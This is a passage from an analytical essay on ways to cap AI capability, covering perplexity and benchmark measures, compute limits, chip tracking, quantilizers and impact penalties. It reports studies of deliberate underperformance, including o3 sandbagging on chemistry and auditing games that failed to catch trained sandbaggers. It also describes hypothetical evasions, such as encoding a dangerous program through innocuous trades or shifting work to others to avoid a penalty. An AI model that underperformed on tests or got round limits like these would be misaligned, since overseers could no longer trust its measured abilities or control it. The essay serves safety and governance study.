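OpenAI's own plot shows how much this can matter, because the score changes little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that over most of that period, the length of task OpenAI's models could complete about half the time rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR later lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, but GPT-5's figure is still dozens of times GPT-4's. A cap on log-perplexity just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of this progress.

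The measure can also rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 was a larger pretrained model than GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's smaller training budget to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and an Epoch analyst believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. On OpenAI's plot, GPT-4.5 scores about as well as GPT-5.5, a much later system. It seems a limit could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable GPT-5.2.

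Pachocki would reply that later training draws out abilities that pretraining already created. GPT-4 could already make good use of written-out reasoning, which motivated OpenAI to build its reasoning models. On this view, log-perplexity is closer to a measure of potential, and capping it would limit the abilities that later training could draw out. That may well be right, but developers took years to draw out the abilities of models at GPT-4's level. Capability could therefore keep rising for years even if everyone complied with the cap, so the cap would have to be set low enough to allow for that growth.

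A model that predicts text better is also not necessarily more accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate of two models does not always have the better perplexity, because a more confident model scores better only if its accuracy is also sufficiently higher.

- Model A is right 80% of the time and gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.7. Its log-perplexity is about 0.53.
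- Model B is right 85% of the time but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99. Its log-perplexity is about 0.70, because it pays heavily for the 15% of cases where it is confidently wrong.

Model B looks less capable although it gets more answers right. The paper also proves that a model can have very low perplexity on a sequence that it predicts incorrectly, but it doesn't show that such sequences are common in a large body of code. This result counts more against relying on small score differences to rank models than against using the measure at all.

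### What the scores predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki agreed that this was not clear in advance, and wrote that he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

So the table of scores and abilities shows what happened at one company. OpenAI improved many things between GPT-4 and the model that scored 0.76, including the later training, and these changes may have contributed as much to the new mathematics as better prediction did. Data from so few models cannot separate these causes.

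The philosopher Toby Ord has a different worry, that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. The curve is nearly flat for years and then falls steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a smaller extent to automation. But the measurement could also have contributed. The test set is small, and newer models may have trained on more code that resembles the snapshot. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer after GPT-4, and if the published scores do not correct for a change in the number of tokens, old and new models are not quite comparable. The 2026 improvement could still be real, and the mathematics results suggest that something did improve. A second test set of a different kind, scored in bits per byte, would do much to settle the question.

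Pachocki proposes stopping partly because people don't know which abilities will appear at a given score. If they knew that models at 0.69 would gain only harmless abilities, they would have no reason to stop there. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to defend any particular number. A developer told to stop at 0.70 could reasonably ask why 0.70 is dangerous and 0.72 is not, and at present nobody has a good answer. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around. It is also practical, because a developer can measure it during pretraining, before drawing out whatever new abilities the model has.

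### Task suites, time horizons and indices

An alternative is to test the abilities people worry about with a task suite, which is a collection of problems such as finding software vulnerabilities or planning laboratory experiments. The score is the share of problems the system solves. A cap could then forbid a system that solves more than, say, 60% of a set of hard cybersecurity tasks. This is much easier to justify than a limit on average prediction error.

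Task suites quickly become less useful, though, because once every new system scores close to 100%, the scores no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI points out that models had mostly saturated the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era by the time of GPT-4, and that it would make little sense to give those older models most modern tests.

A high score can also reflect familiarity. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* measured how well the word frequencies in a body of training text match those in a benchmark:

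$$H = -\sum_{w} q(w)\log p(w)$$

Here $q(w)$ is the frequency of word $w$ in the benchmark and $p(w)$ is its frequency in the training text. This measure ignores word order, so it cannot reflect reasoning, yet it predicted how the choice of training text would affect benchmark scores. The finding covers many standard benchmarks and may apply less to unsolved research problems, but it suggests that a regulator would need to keep writing new tasks.

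METR's time horizon puts tasks on a common scale by using the time that skilled people need for them. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, roughly of the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

where $t$ is the time a task takes people, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the model succeeds half the time. If $h$ is four hours and $\alpha$ is 0.7, the model succeeds on about 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

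A limit in hours is easy to understand, which is an advantage for a law, but long time horizons are hard to measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A cap above human level would need much longer tasks. Timing people on a year-long project is slow and expensive, and nobody can record a human time for work that no person can do.

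The hours are also probably not proportional to capability. METR's estimates rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability rose in proportion, this single update would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI before it, which hardly anyone would accept. A law could still set a limit of 100 hours, but it should not treat the step from 50 to 100 as equal to fifty steps of one hour.

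The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. Epoch chooses the values that best fit the observed scores:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Because harder benchmarks get a higher $D_b$, the index can compare models tested on different benchmarks. GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 167. Unlike log-perplexity, the index reflects the gains from reasoning training.

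The units of Epoch's index are conventional. Epoch once gave GPT-5 a value of 2.7 on an earlier scale, so GPT-5's score of 150 doesn't mean it is 19% more capable than GPT-4. The bigger problem for a cap is that the formula stretches differences near the top of a benchmark. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% adds one unit of capability, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. A few wrongly marked questions could account for the second change. Epoch can fix this by adding harder benchmarks, but it then refits the whole index, which may change the scores of existing models. A developer that complied with a limit of 170 one month might breach it the next without changing anything. If a law froze the set of benchmarks to prevent this, the index would eventually saturate like any other test.

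### Why a test gives only a lower bound

All task-based measures share a difficulty that matters more for a cap than for ordinary product comparisons. A test result depends on how the testers get the system to perform: the instructions, the tools, the time it has to think, and any extra training. Let $S(e)$ be its true success rate on a set of tasks under method $e$. Its capability on those tasks is the highest rate that any method would bring out:

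$$C = \max_{e} S(e)$$

Testers can try only some of these methods, so the best score they find is at most $C$. A score below the cap's level $L$ therefore does not show that the system complies, but a score above $L$ shows that it breaches the cap, provided the tasks are fresh and the test is sound. Otherwise, memorised answers, cheating or luck can inflate the score.

GPT-4's undeveloped ability to reason at length shows that a gap between measured and potential ability can arise without anyone intending it. Even an honest, careful tester in 2023 could not have measured the ability that OpenAI's later training methods would bring out.

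A system may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) placed OpenAI's o3 in a simulated setting where it found a document suggesting that developers would not deploy a model that did too well at chemistry. In some runs, o3 deliberately answered chemistry questions wrongly. The researchers had planted the document to see whether this would happen, so the result is weak evidence of how often models do it in ordinary use. But a cap creates a similar situation in practice, because a system that scores too high faces restrictions.

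Deliberate underperformance is hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team train models to underperform under certain conditions and another team try to identify them. The second team could not reliably tell these models from ordinary ones. Further training on a single correct demonstration did recover the hidden performance, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too. That produces false alarms when the goal is to catch dishonest models, but it is less of a problem for enforcing a cap, because the cap is supposed to cover any ability that a little training can bring out.

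This method is less certain to work far above human level. The testers trained the system on correct demonstrations, and people may be unable to supply these for tasks that no person can do. Testers might get around this for problems with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs, by rewarding the system whenever a proof passes. They would have less evidence of what to reward in tasks like long-term planning or persuasion.

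It has also become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as scores approach the 0.68 to 0.70 window, where he also thinks new capabilities will appear.

Log-perplexity is less exposed to deliberate underperformance because the tester reads the probabilities directly from the pretrained model, without asking it to attempt a task. A model could in principle learn to predict badly on text that looks like a test, but pretraining strongly discourages this because it rewards good prediction everywhere. This is a decent reason to use the score alongside task suites, as Pachocki suggests. A regulator would still need a safety margin between the permitted test score and the capability it wants to forbid. Judging by GPT-4, the right margin can be large and hard to know in advance.

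## Limiting compute, speed and memory

Limiting inputs is attractive because a developer can estimate the size of a training run before it starts, but nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. The main input is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. With the same algorithm and enough good data, a model trained with more compute predicts text better and usually does better on tasks.

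If a developer has $n$ chips that can each perform $s$ operations a second, and keeps them busy for a fraction $u$ of the time $T$, the total is

$$Q = n\,s\,u\,T$$

For example, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about $10^{15}$ operations a second and running at 40% of that rate, would take about nine and a half months to reach $10^{27}$ FLOP. A limit on the number of chips alone wouldn't prevent this, because half as many chips could do the same work in twice the time. A limit on $Q$ restricts how much a model can learn. A limit on operations per second while the model runs restricts how fast it works and how many copies can run at once, and a limit on memory restricts how large it can be.

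### Stunting and artificial stupidity

The oldest version of this idea is stunting, Bostrom's method of giving a system inferior hardware or poor information. He thought a system stunted too little may find a way to make itself smarter, while one stunted too much is just another weak program.

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) tried to set numerical limits that would keep an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad abilities of a person, at or below the average person's level. They proposed at most 10 gigabytes of storage, because the compressed text of English Wikipedia took up about 12, and they thought a system with immediate access to all of it would already be superintelligent in quality. They would also slow its image processing to human speed and give it human biases. One of these, the planning fallacy, is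 people's habit of underestimating how long things take, and it might spoil an AGI's plan to seize power.

A fixed memory limit allows more ability as developers learn to fit more into the same space, so the 10-gigabyte figure is less restrictive than it once was. At four bits for each parameter (a number the model learns in training), 10 gigabytes holds about 20 billion parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model of about that size, does substantially better on a broad exam called MMLU than GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

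Slow hardware doesn't rule out better reasoning either. A program that reads from the top of an alphabetical list of a billion names needs 500 million steps on average to find a given name. One that keeps halving the list needs about 30, so it would finish first even on a computer a million times slower. Trazzi and Yampolskiy conceded that a machine might get more out of each operation than a person does, since nothing guarantees that evolution made the brain's algorithms optimal. They also accepted that nobody could build a safe superintelligence from their design, so it is a way to avoid superintelligence rather than cap one.

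### Limits on training and on speed

More recent proposals also limit training compute, which has more to do with the quality of a model's reasoning. In *Close the Gates* (2024), the physicist Anthony Aguirre gave example ceilings of $10^{26}$ FLOP for training and $10^{16}$ FLOP per second for running a model. In the expanded version, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he raised them to $10^{27}$ and $10^{20}$, and wanted developers to report any model above $10^{25}$ FLOP or $10^{18}$ FLOP per second. The new training limit was about 50 times the roughly $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP used to train GPT-4, and more than any system had been trained with by then. He expected regulators to adjust it.

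The new speed limit is much looser than the old one. Aguirre estimated that a model must produce about 7 tokens a second to keep up with human thought, and cited a leaked figure of $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ operations per token for GPT-4. By these figures, the old limit of $10^{16}$ FLOP per second allows about 18 tokens a second, or two and a half times human pace. The new limit allows about 180,000, enough for some 25,000 streams of text at human pace. The limits also differ in scope, since the old one applied to a single network and the new one covers a system of connected networks. Still, the old limit would have held a GPT-4-sized model near human speed, while the new one permits a large workforce of copies, which a cap on each copy also fails to prevent.

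Aguirre chose compute because it tracks capability fairly well, inspectors can audit it with little ambiguity, and large amounts are very hard to obtain. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of AI chips.

He also called compute a blunt tool, because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. In his view, the most acute danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman at its task but does little else, and its training took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. He would therefore use the compute limit as a backstop and make developers liable, even without fault, for any harm from a system with all three properties. Systems that lack one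 of them would face lighter rules.

This scheme would not restrict most useful narrow tools. But Aguirre acknowledges that pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor $g$ each year, then after $t$ years a fixed limit $Q_0$ admits what would once have required $Q_0\,g^t$. It admits what once needed ten times the compute after

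$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln g}$$

years. A lot depends on $g$, and the estimates differ widely.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold drop each year. The estimate covers only pretraining.

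Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a combined capability score of the kind behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's capability $C$ depends on its training compute $Q$ as

$$C = k\ln Q + b$$

where $b$ rises as algorithms improve. To find $k$, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family shares one training recipe. This gave an average of 0.168. At the frontier, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6. The three families gave quite different values of $k$, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

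The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has also drafted an international agreement to limit AI development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the most compute-efficient models at each level of capability from 2023 to 2025. A weighted average of the slopes is 60-fold a year, and the median is 16-fold. The paper's overall expectation for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The guess in the Epoch AI piece is 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

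| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until a fixed limit admits ten times as much | Level to which a $10^{27}$ limit must fall after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 2.1 | $3.7 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1.3 | $4.6 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1.0 | $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ |
| MIRI, highest estimate | 60-fold | 0.6 | $4.6 \times 10^{21}$ |

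The 60-fold figure probably overstates how fast a limit would erode if everyone complied with it. Trends fitted to a handful of models are unreliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. That pace, sustained for a year, would imply an absurd $5^{12}$-fold gain, or about 240 million. MIRI also measured catch-up, meaning how little compute later developers need to reach a level that somebody has already reached. Some do so by learning from a stronger model's output. Under a limit that everyone obeyed, there would be no stronger model to learn from. The faster rates would become more relevant once somebody had broken the limit.

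A regulator could lower the limit to match, and Aguirre would give an international agency the power to do so. The last column of the table shows what this would involve. A limit that started at 50 times GPT-4's training compute and fell 6-fold a year would forbid a run of GPT-4's size within three years. If it fell 60-fold a year, then after three years a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, could reach the limit by running for about five months, and nobody could police that.

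The regulator would also have to guess the rate. If it lowered the limit threefold a year while the true rate was tenfold, after two years the limit would allow about 11 times as much effective compute as intended. The regulator could instead train test models each year with the best known methods and measure how much compute they needed to reach a fixed score. But developers keep many of their best methods secret, and results from small models might not hold for large ones.

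Some algorithmic improvements increase efficiency more at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a paper led by Hans Gundlach, compared the modern transformer architecture with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Extended to $10^{23}$, the trend gives a factor of over 20,000. If the trend holds that far, much of the measured progress came from running a few good ideas on ever more compute, and a compute limit would slow the algorithmic progress that weakens the limit. But the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI attributes much of the recent improvement to better training data, which a compute limit would do less to stop.

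Even a fixed limit on training compute would probably slow AI progress. Ho and colleagues found in 2025 that the best models were gaining about 0.55 units of capability a year on their scale. They estimated that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) if training compute stopped growing. On the central estimate, freezing compute would cut the pace by a little under half. Because capability would still grow, someone would have to keep lowering the limit for it to act as a cap.

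### Longer reasoning and distillation

A limit on training also doesn't cover the compute a model uses for written-out reasoning when it runs. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests as much as they would have with about ten times more training compute. A speed limit doesn't prevent such gains, because a slow system can reason for longer.

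Aguirre would address this by counting all the computation behind each output, including training, toward the $10^{27}$ total. A model that took $6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train would have $4 \times 10^{26}$ left for any one answer, enough for about 46 days at the maximum speed. But his count stops wherever a person has made a significant change to the input. An operator could perhaps halt the system after a month, rewrite part of its notes and start it again with a fresh allowance, so the strength of the limit would depend heavily on how "significant" is defined.

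The other leak is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. If someone broke the limit and trained a model with $10^{28}$ FLOP, distilling it at the same ratio would take only $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, well under the limit.

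Aguirre would count the larger model's compute too, so the copy would still be illegal. That would be hard to prove, because chip records would show how many operations the copy took but might not show which model generated its training text. A single violation could thus give many other developers capabilities that the limit was supposed to prevent, and each of their training runs would look lawful.

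### What chips can report

To enforce any of these limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are and what they are doing. Chips can help with both if each one holds a secret cryptographic key that it uses to sign messages.

A trusted station can determine roughly where a chip is by sending it a query and timing the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer without extracting its signing key or moving the chip.

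Metering goes further by having a regulator or manufacturer license a chip for a certain number of operations, after which the chip stops unless it receives a new licence. Aguirre also describes chips that connect only to approved partners, which limits the size of a cluster. Other chips he describes produce a signed record of the code, data and compute in a training run, and this record is the closest match to a limit on training compute.

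By late 2026, location checks were in partial use and US lawmakers were considering the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to track exported AI chips but let them do so through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. At the end of November, it said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export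 controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

These measures are meant to stop smuggling and would only partly enforce a compute limit. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes committee text that applies to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not cover an American developer's data centre at home. A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes how some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, and those chips would pass a location check.

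The bill also wouldn't let anyone switch off a chip found in the wrong place. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That would be close to metering, but enforcing a limit like $10^{27}$ FLOP would still require counting operations.

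Chips already outside control are also a problem, because a new rule for chips leaving the factory would not cover them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If all of them matched an H100 and someone ran them as one cluster at 40% utilization, they could perform $10^{27}$ FLOP in about two months. In practice they are probably scattered among many owners, which makes this much harder.

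### Why limit compute despite the leaks

The best argument for a compute limit is that it can stop a training run before it produces a model. Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability, which are closer to what people worry about, but testers can measure a model's capability only once the model exists. By then the developer has paid for it, and Aguirre points out that there will be enormous pressure to use it and a risk that someone steals it. A compute limit also doesn't depend on capability tests, in which a model could hide an ability by deliberately underperforming.

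Chips are also much easier to control than algorithms. Someone can copy a new training method across a border in seconds, whereas a cluster that can reach $10^{27}$ FLOP in under a year needs a lot of electricity and roughly 100,000 advanced chips, whose supply chain has very few manufacturers. Inspectors could miss a few thousand chips and still catch a cluster of that size. This advantage shrinks each time the regulator lowers the limit, because smaller clusters can then exceed it and there are many more of them to watch. Compute limits are therefore likely to work best in their first few years, while illegal training runs are still too large to hide.

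## Limiting what the system tries to achieve

A compute limit restricts only what goes into a system, so it weakens as algorithms improve. Developers could instead limit what the system aims for, while making it as capable as they can. A locksmith who only wants to get back into her own house has no reason to open her neighbours' doors, however skilled she is. If engineers could give a superintelligence an aim that modest, it might leave most of its ability unused.

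### Bounded utility and the price of certainty

Suppose engineers want 100 paperclips and worry that the system will turn everything it can reach into paperclips. The obvious first step is a bounded utility function, which is one with a maximum:

$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if at least 100 paperclips exist} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the agent's utility function reaches its maximum of 1 at 100 paperclips, the 101st is worth nothing, so the agent has no reason to risk a certain 100 for a chance at more. An agent that values every paperclip equally would give up a certain 100 for a one-in-a-million chance of a billion, since the gamble yields 1,000 on average. Under the bounded function, the certain 100 is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.000001.

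But the agent still has a reason to keep working after it has made the paperclips. Suppose its sensors leave it 99.9% sure that the count is right. Better cameras and a recount would raise that to 99.99%, which adds 0.0009 to its expected utility. The gain is tiny, but $U$ includes no penalty for pursuing it, so a maximiser buys the cameras. Utility can't exceed 1, and expected utility stays below 1 as long as any doubt remains, so the agent always has a reason to keep checking. A reader's comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, describes how this could end, with an AI that finishes its task and then uses up the world's resources to make sure it measured the result correctly.

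The engineers could penalize the agent for effort by subtracting $cE$ from its utility, where $E$ is the effort it uses and $c$ is the penalty per unit. Suppose each tenfold cut in doubt takes one unit of effort and $c = 0.0001$. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% gains 0.0009, which is more than the penalty, so the agent does it. The next step gains only 0.00009, which is less than the penalty, so the agent stops. But $E$ has to include everything, because if it counts only the agent's own electricity, the agent can avoid the penalty by persuading someone else to do the recounting.

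### Satisficing

A satisficer, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, looks for an outcome that is good enough. It accepts any action $a$ with $EU(a) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.99 and the agent has these plans for making 100 paperclips:

| Plan | Chance of success | Maximiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run one wire-bending machine | 99.5% | Rejects | Accepts |
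| Run it and keep a spare | 99.9% | Rejects | Accepts |
| Seize a steelworks and guard it | 99.999% | Chooses | Accepts |

The satisficer doesn't need to seize the steelworks, which is an improvement, but nothing in its design rules that out. It follows the first acceptable plan it finds, and the definition doesn't specify which plan that will be. An ordinary company would probably think of the machine first. It's much less clear what a superintelligence would think of first, and one acceptable plan might be to build a maximiser and give it the job. So the design needs a rule for choosing among acceptable plans.

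### Quantilizers

A quantilizer chooses at random from the best fraction of a trusted set of actions. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed it for cases where a utility function leaves out something people care about. The abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that maximises its stock-market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

The designer first chooses a base distribution $\gamma$, which gives each action a probability. It could describe the trades that a competent human trader might make, for instance. The designer also picks a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to $q$, and draws one of these at random:

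$$P(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An action on the boundary gets the remaining probability. At $q = 1$ the quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions that the base distribution allows.

No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\gamma$. Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm an action does, which the designer may know nothing about. Multiplying each probability by the harm and adding up gives the guarantee:

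$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

If human traders would cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would cause it at most one time in 10,000. A maximiser would cause it every time if the disastrous trade had the highest expected profit.

The quantilizer is also the most useful policy that meets this guarantee. If you don't know which harms matter, the bound has to hold for all of them, including a harm caused by only one action. So no action $a$ can have a probability above $\gamma(a)/q$. Usefulness is highest within those limits when the best action gets as much probability as allowed, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to one, which is how the quantilizer assigns them.

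Keeping the safety bound useful limits how much ability the quantilizer can use. With $q = 0.01$, it performs roughly like the best of 100 attempts drawn from the base distribution. If people would come up with a working cure for some disease once in a trillion attempts, $q$ has to be around $10^{-12}$ for the quantilizer to find it reliably. At that setting, the upper bound on the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster is a million, which is useless because probabilities can't exceed 1. A quantilizer built on human actions therefore seems to offer very good human performance with a real guarantee, but not much more. A far superhuman one would need a base distribution of superhuman actions, and someone would have to establish that those are safe.

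### Repeated choices and unsafe base distributions

The guarantee covers one decision. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance per decision under the base distribution, the chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 independent decisions is about 1%. With $q = 0.01$, that could rise to 63%, even though the expected harm is still at most 100 times that of the base distribution.

The problem is worse if the harm depends on a combination of choices. Suppose a disaster needs three particular actions in a row, each with a base probability of 1%. People would take all three one time in a million. If each action makes up the whole top 1% at its step, the quantilizer takes all three with certainty, which multiplies the risk by $100^3$.

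Another example is a trading system that buys or sells one share every minute. Each option has a base probability of one half, so choosing it can at most double its probability, and no single trade looks suspicious. But suppose a computer elsewhere records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, then runs the record as a program after a million minutes. The system could write any program this way, including one for a dangerous AI.

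A designer can restore the guarantee by quantilizing once over complete sequences of actions, so that the whole million-minute record is at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. The improvement over human performance is then spread across all million minutes, so each trade improves only slightly. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* studies the middle ground, where each action changes the situation for the next one, and gives an algorithm that finds the best policy in a reasonable time. But it assumes that the harm from each action is nearly independent of the others, and the encoded program's harm comes from the combination of actions.

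The base distribution may also be unsafe. If 1% of its actions are disastrous, then $q = 0.01$ guarantees nothing, because the disastrous actions could be the entire top 1%. Ordinary human actions may be a less safe base than they look, because many of them probably have large good and bad effects far in the future that roughly cancel out. A quantilizer that selects on something unrelated could keep the bad effects and lose the good ones. In practice, a very accurate model of one person might also predict a single action with near certainty, which leaves the quantilizer nothing to choose between.

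### How quantilizers have performed

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee is useful. He split the designer's true goal into a stated reward $U$ and an unstated part $I$. If the unstated part can only subtract from the score, and human demonstrators lose at most $k$ on it on average, the quantilizer's expected true score is at least

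$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

The corresponding guarantee for plain imitation is the demonstrators' average stated reward minus $k$. With $k = 0.1$ and $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer could lose up to 1 point, while imitation could lose up to 0.1. The quantilizer's guarantee is therefore better only if the top tenth of demonstrations averages more than 0.9 points above the overall average on the stated reward. If the unstated part can also add to the score without limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee, because large unstated gains could offset large unstated losses in the demonstrators' average.

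Carey then trained agents on simple simulations with deliberately bad stated rewards. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the stated reward was for leaning forward. An agent trained to maximise that reward leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers to keep scoring points, which the designer wanted to forbid.

Quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three tasks. Against plain imitation they did much less well. The hopping robot improved substantially on imitation at $q = 0.01$, but in pinball and in a car-driving task the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task where the theory provided a guarantee. The trained agents only approximated true quantilizers, from a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, so I wouldn't

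 read much into the exact ranking.

Nobody has a settled way to train a quantilizer directly. A reply to a reader in Forethought's newsletter calls this an open problem, and LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something engineers could build. But a developer can easily approximate one by sampling 100 answers from a language model and using the one that scores best. No answer becomes more than 100 times as likely as before, so this has the same bound as $q = 0.01$, with the model's usual behaviour as the base distribution. It also has the same weakness, because the bound is only as good as that behaviour.

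### Penalties for impact

A quantilizer limits harm by staying close to familiar actions. An impact penalty lets the system choose unfamiliar actions but penalizes it for changing the world. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes the purpose as getting an AI to do its task and "do nothing else", but warns that low impact is hard to define formally.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from the utility function

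$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ rewards the task, $R$ measures impact, and $\mu$ sets how much impact matters. They want $u$ to be bounded, with a score near the maximum fairly easy to reach. Suppose $u$ runs from 0 to 1 and $\mu$ is 10. A modest plan with $u = 0.95$ and $R = 0.01$ scores 0.85, while a sweeping plan with $u = 1$ and $R = 0.6$ scores −5. If $u$ instead counted paperclips without limit, a sweeping plan that made a million of them would easily pay its penalty of 6.

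To measure $R$, Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world where the AI runs with the world where it never came on. They imagine that the signal to start it passes through a wire with a tiny chance of failure. Call the signal getting through $X$ and its failure $\neg X$. They then describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Writing $V_w$ for the values these variables take in a world $w$, one candidate measure is

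$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

The variables don't have to be ones anyone cares about, and can include the air pressure in Dhaka. The hope is that a system can't take over the world without disturbing some of them. Because the penalty is based on probabilities, it is small for effects the AI could not have predicted, even large ones, such as when it makes breakfast for an undecided voter who then swings a close election.

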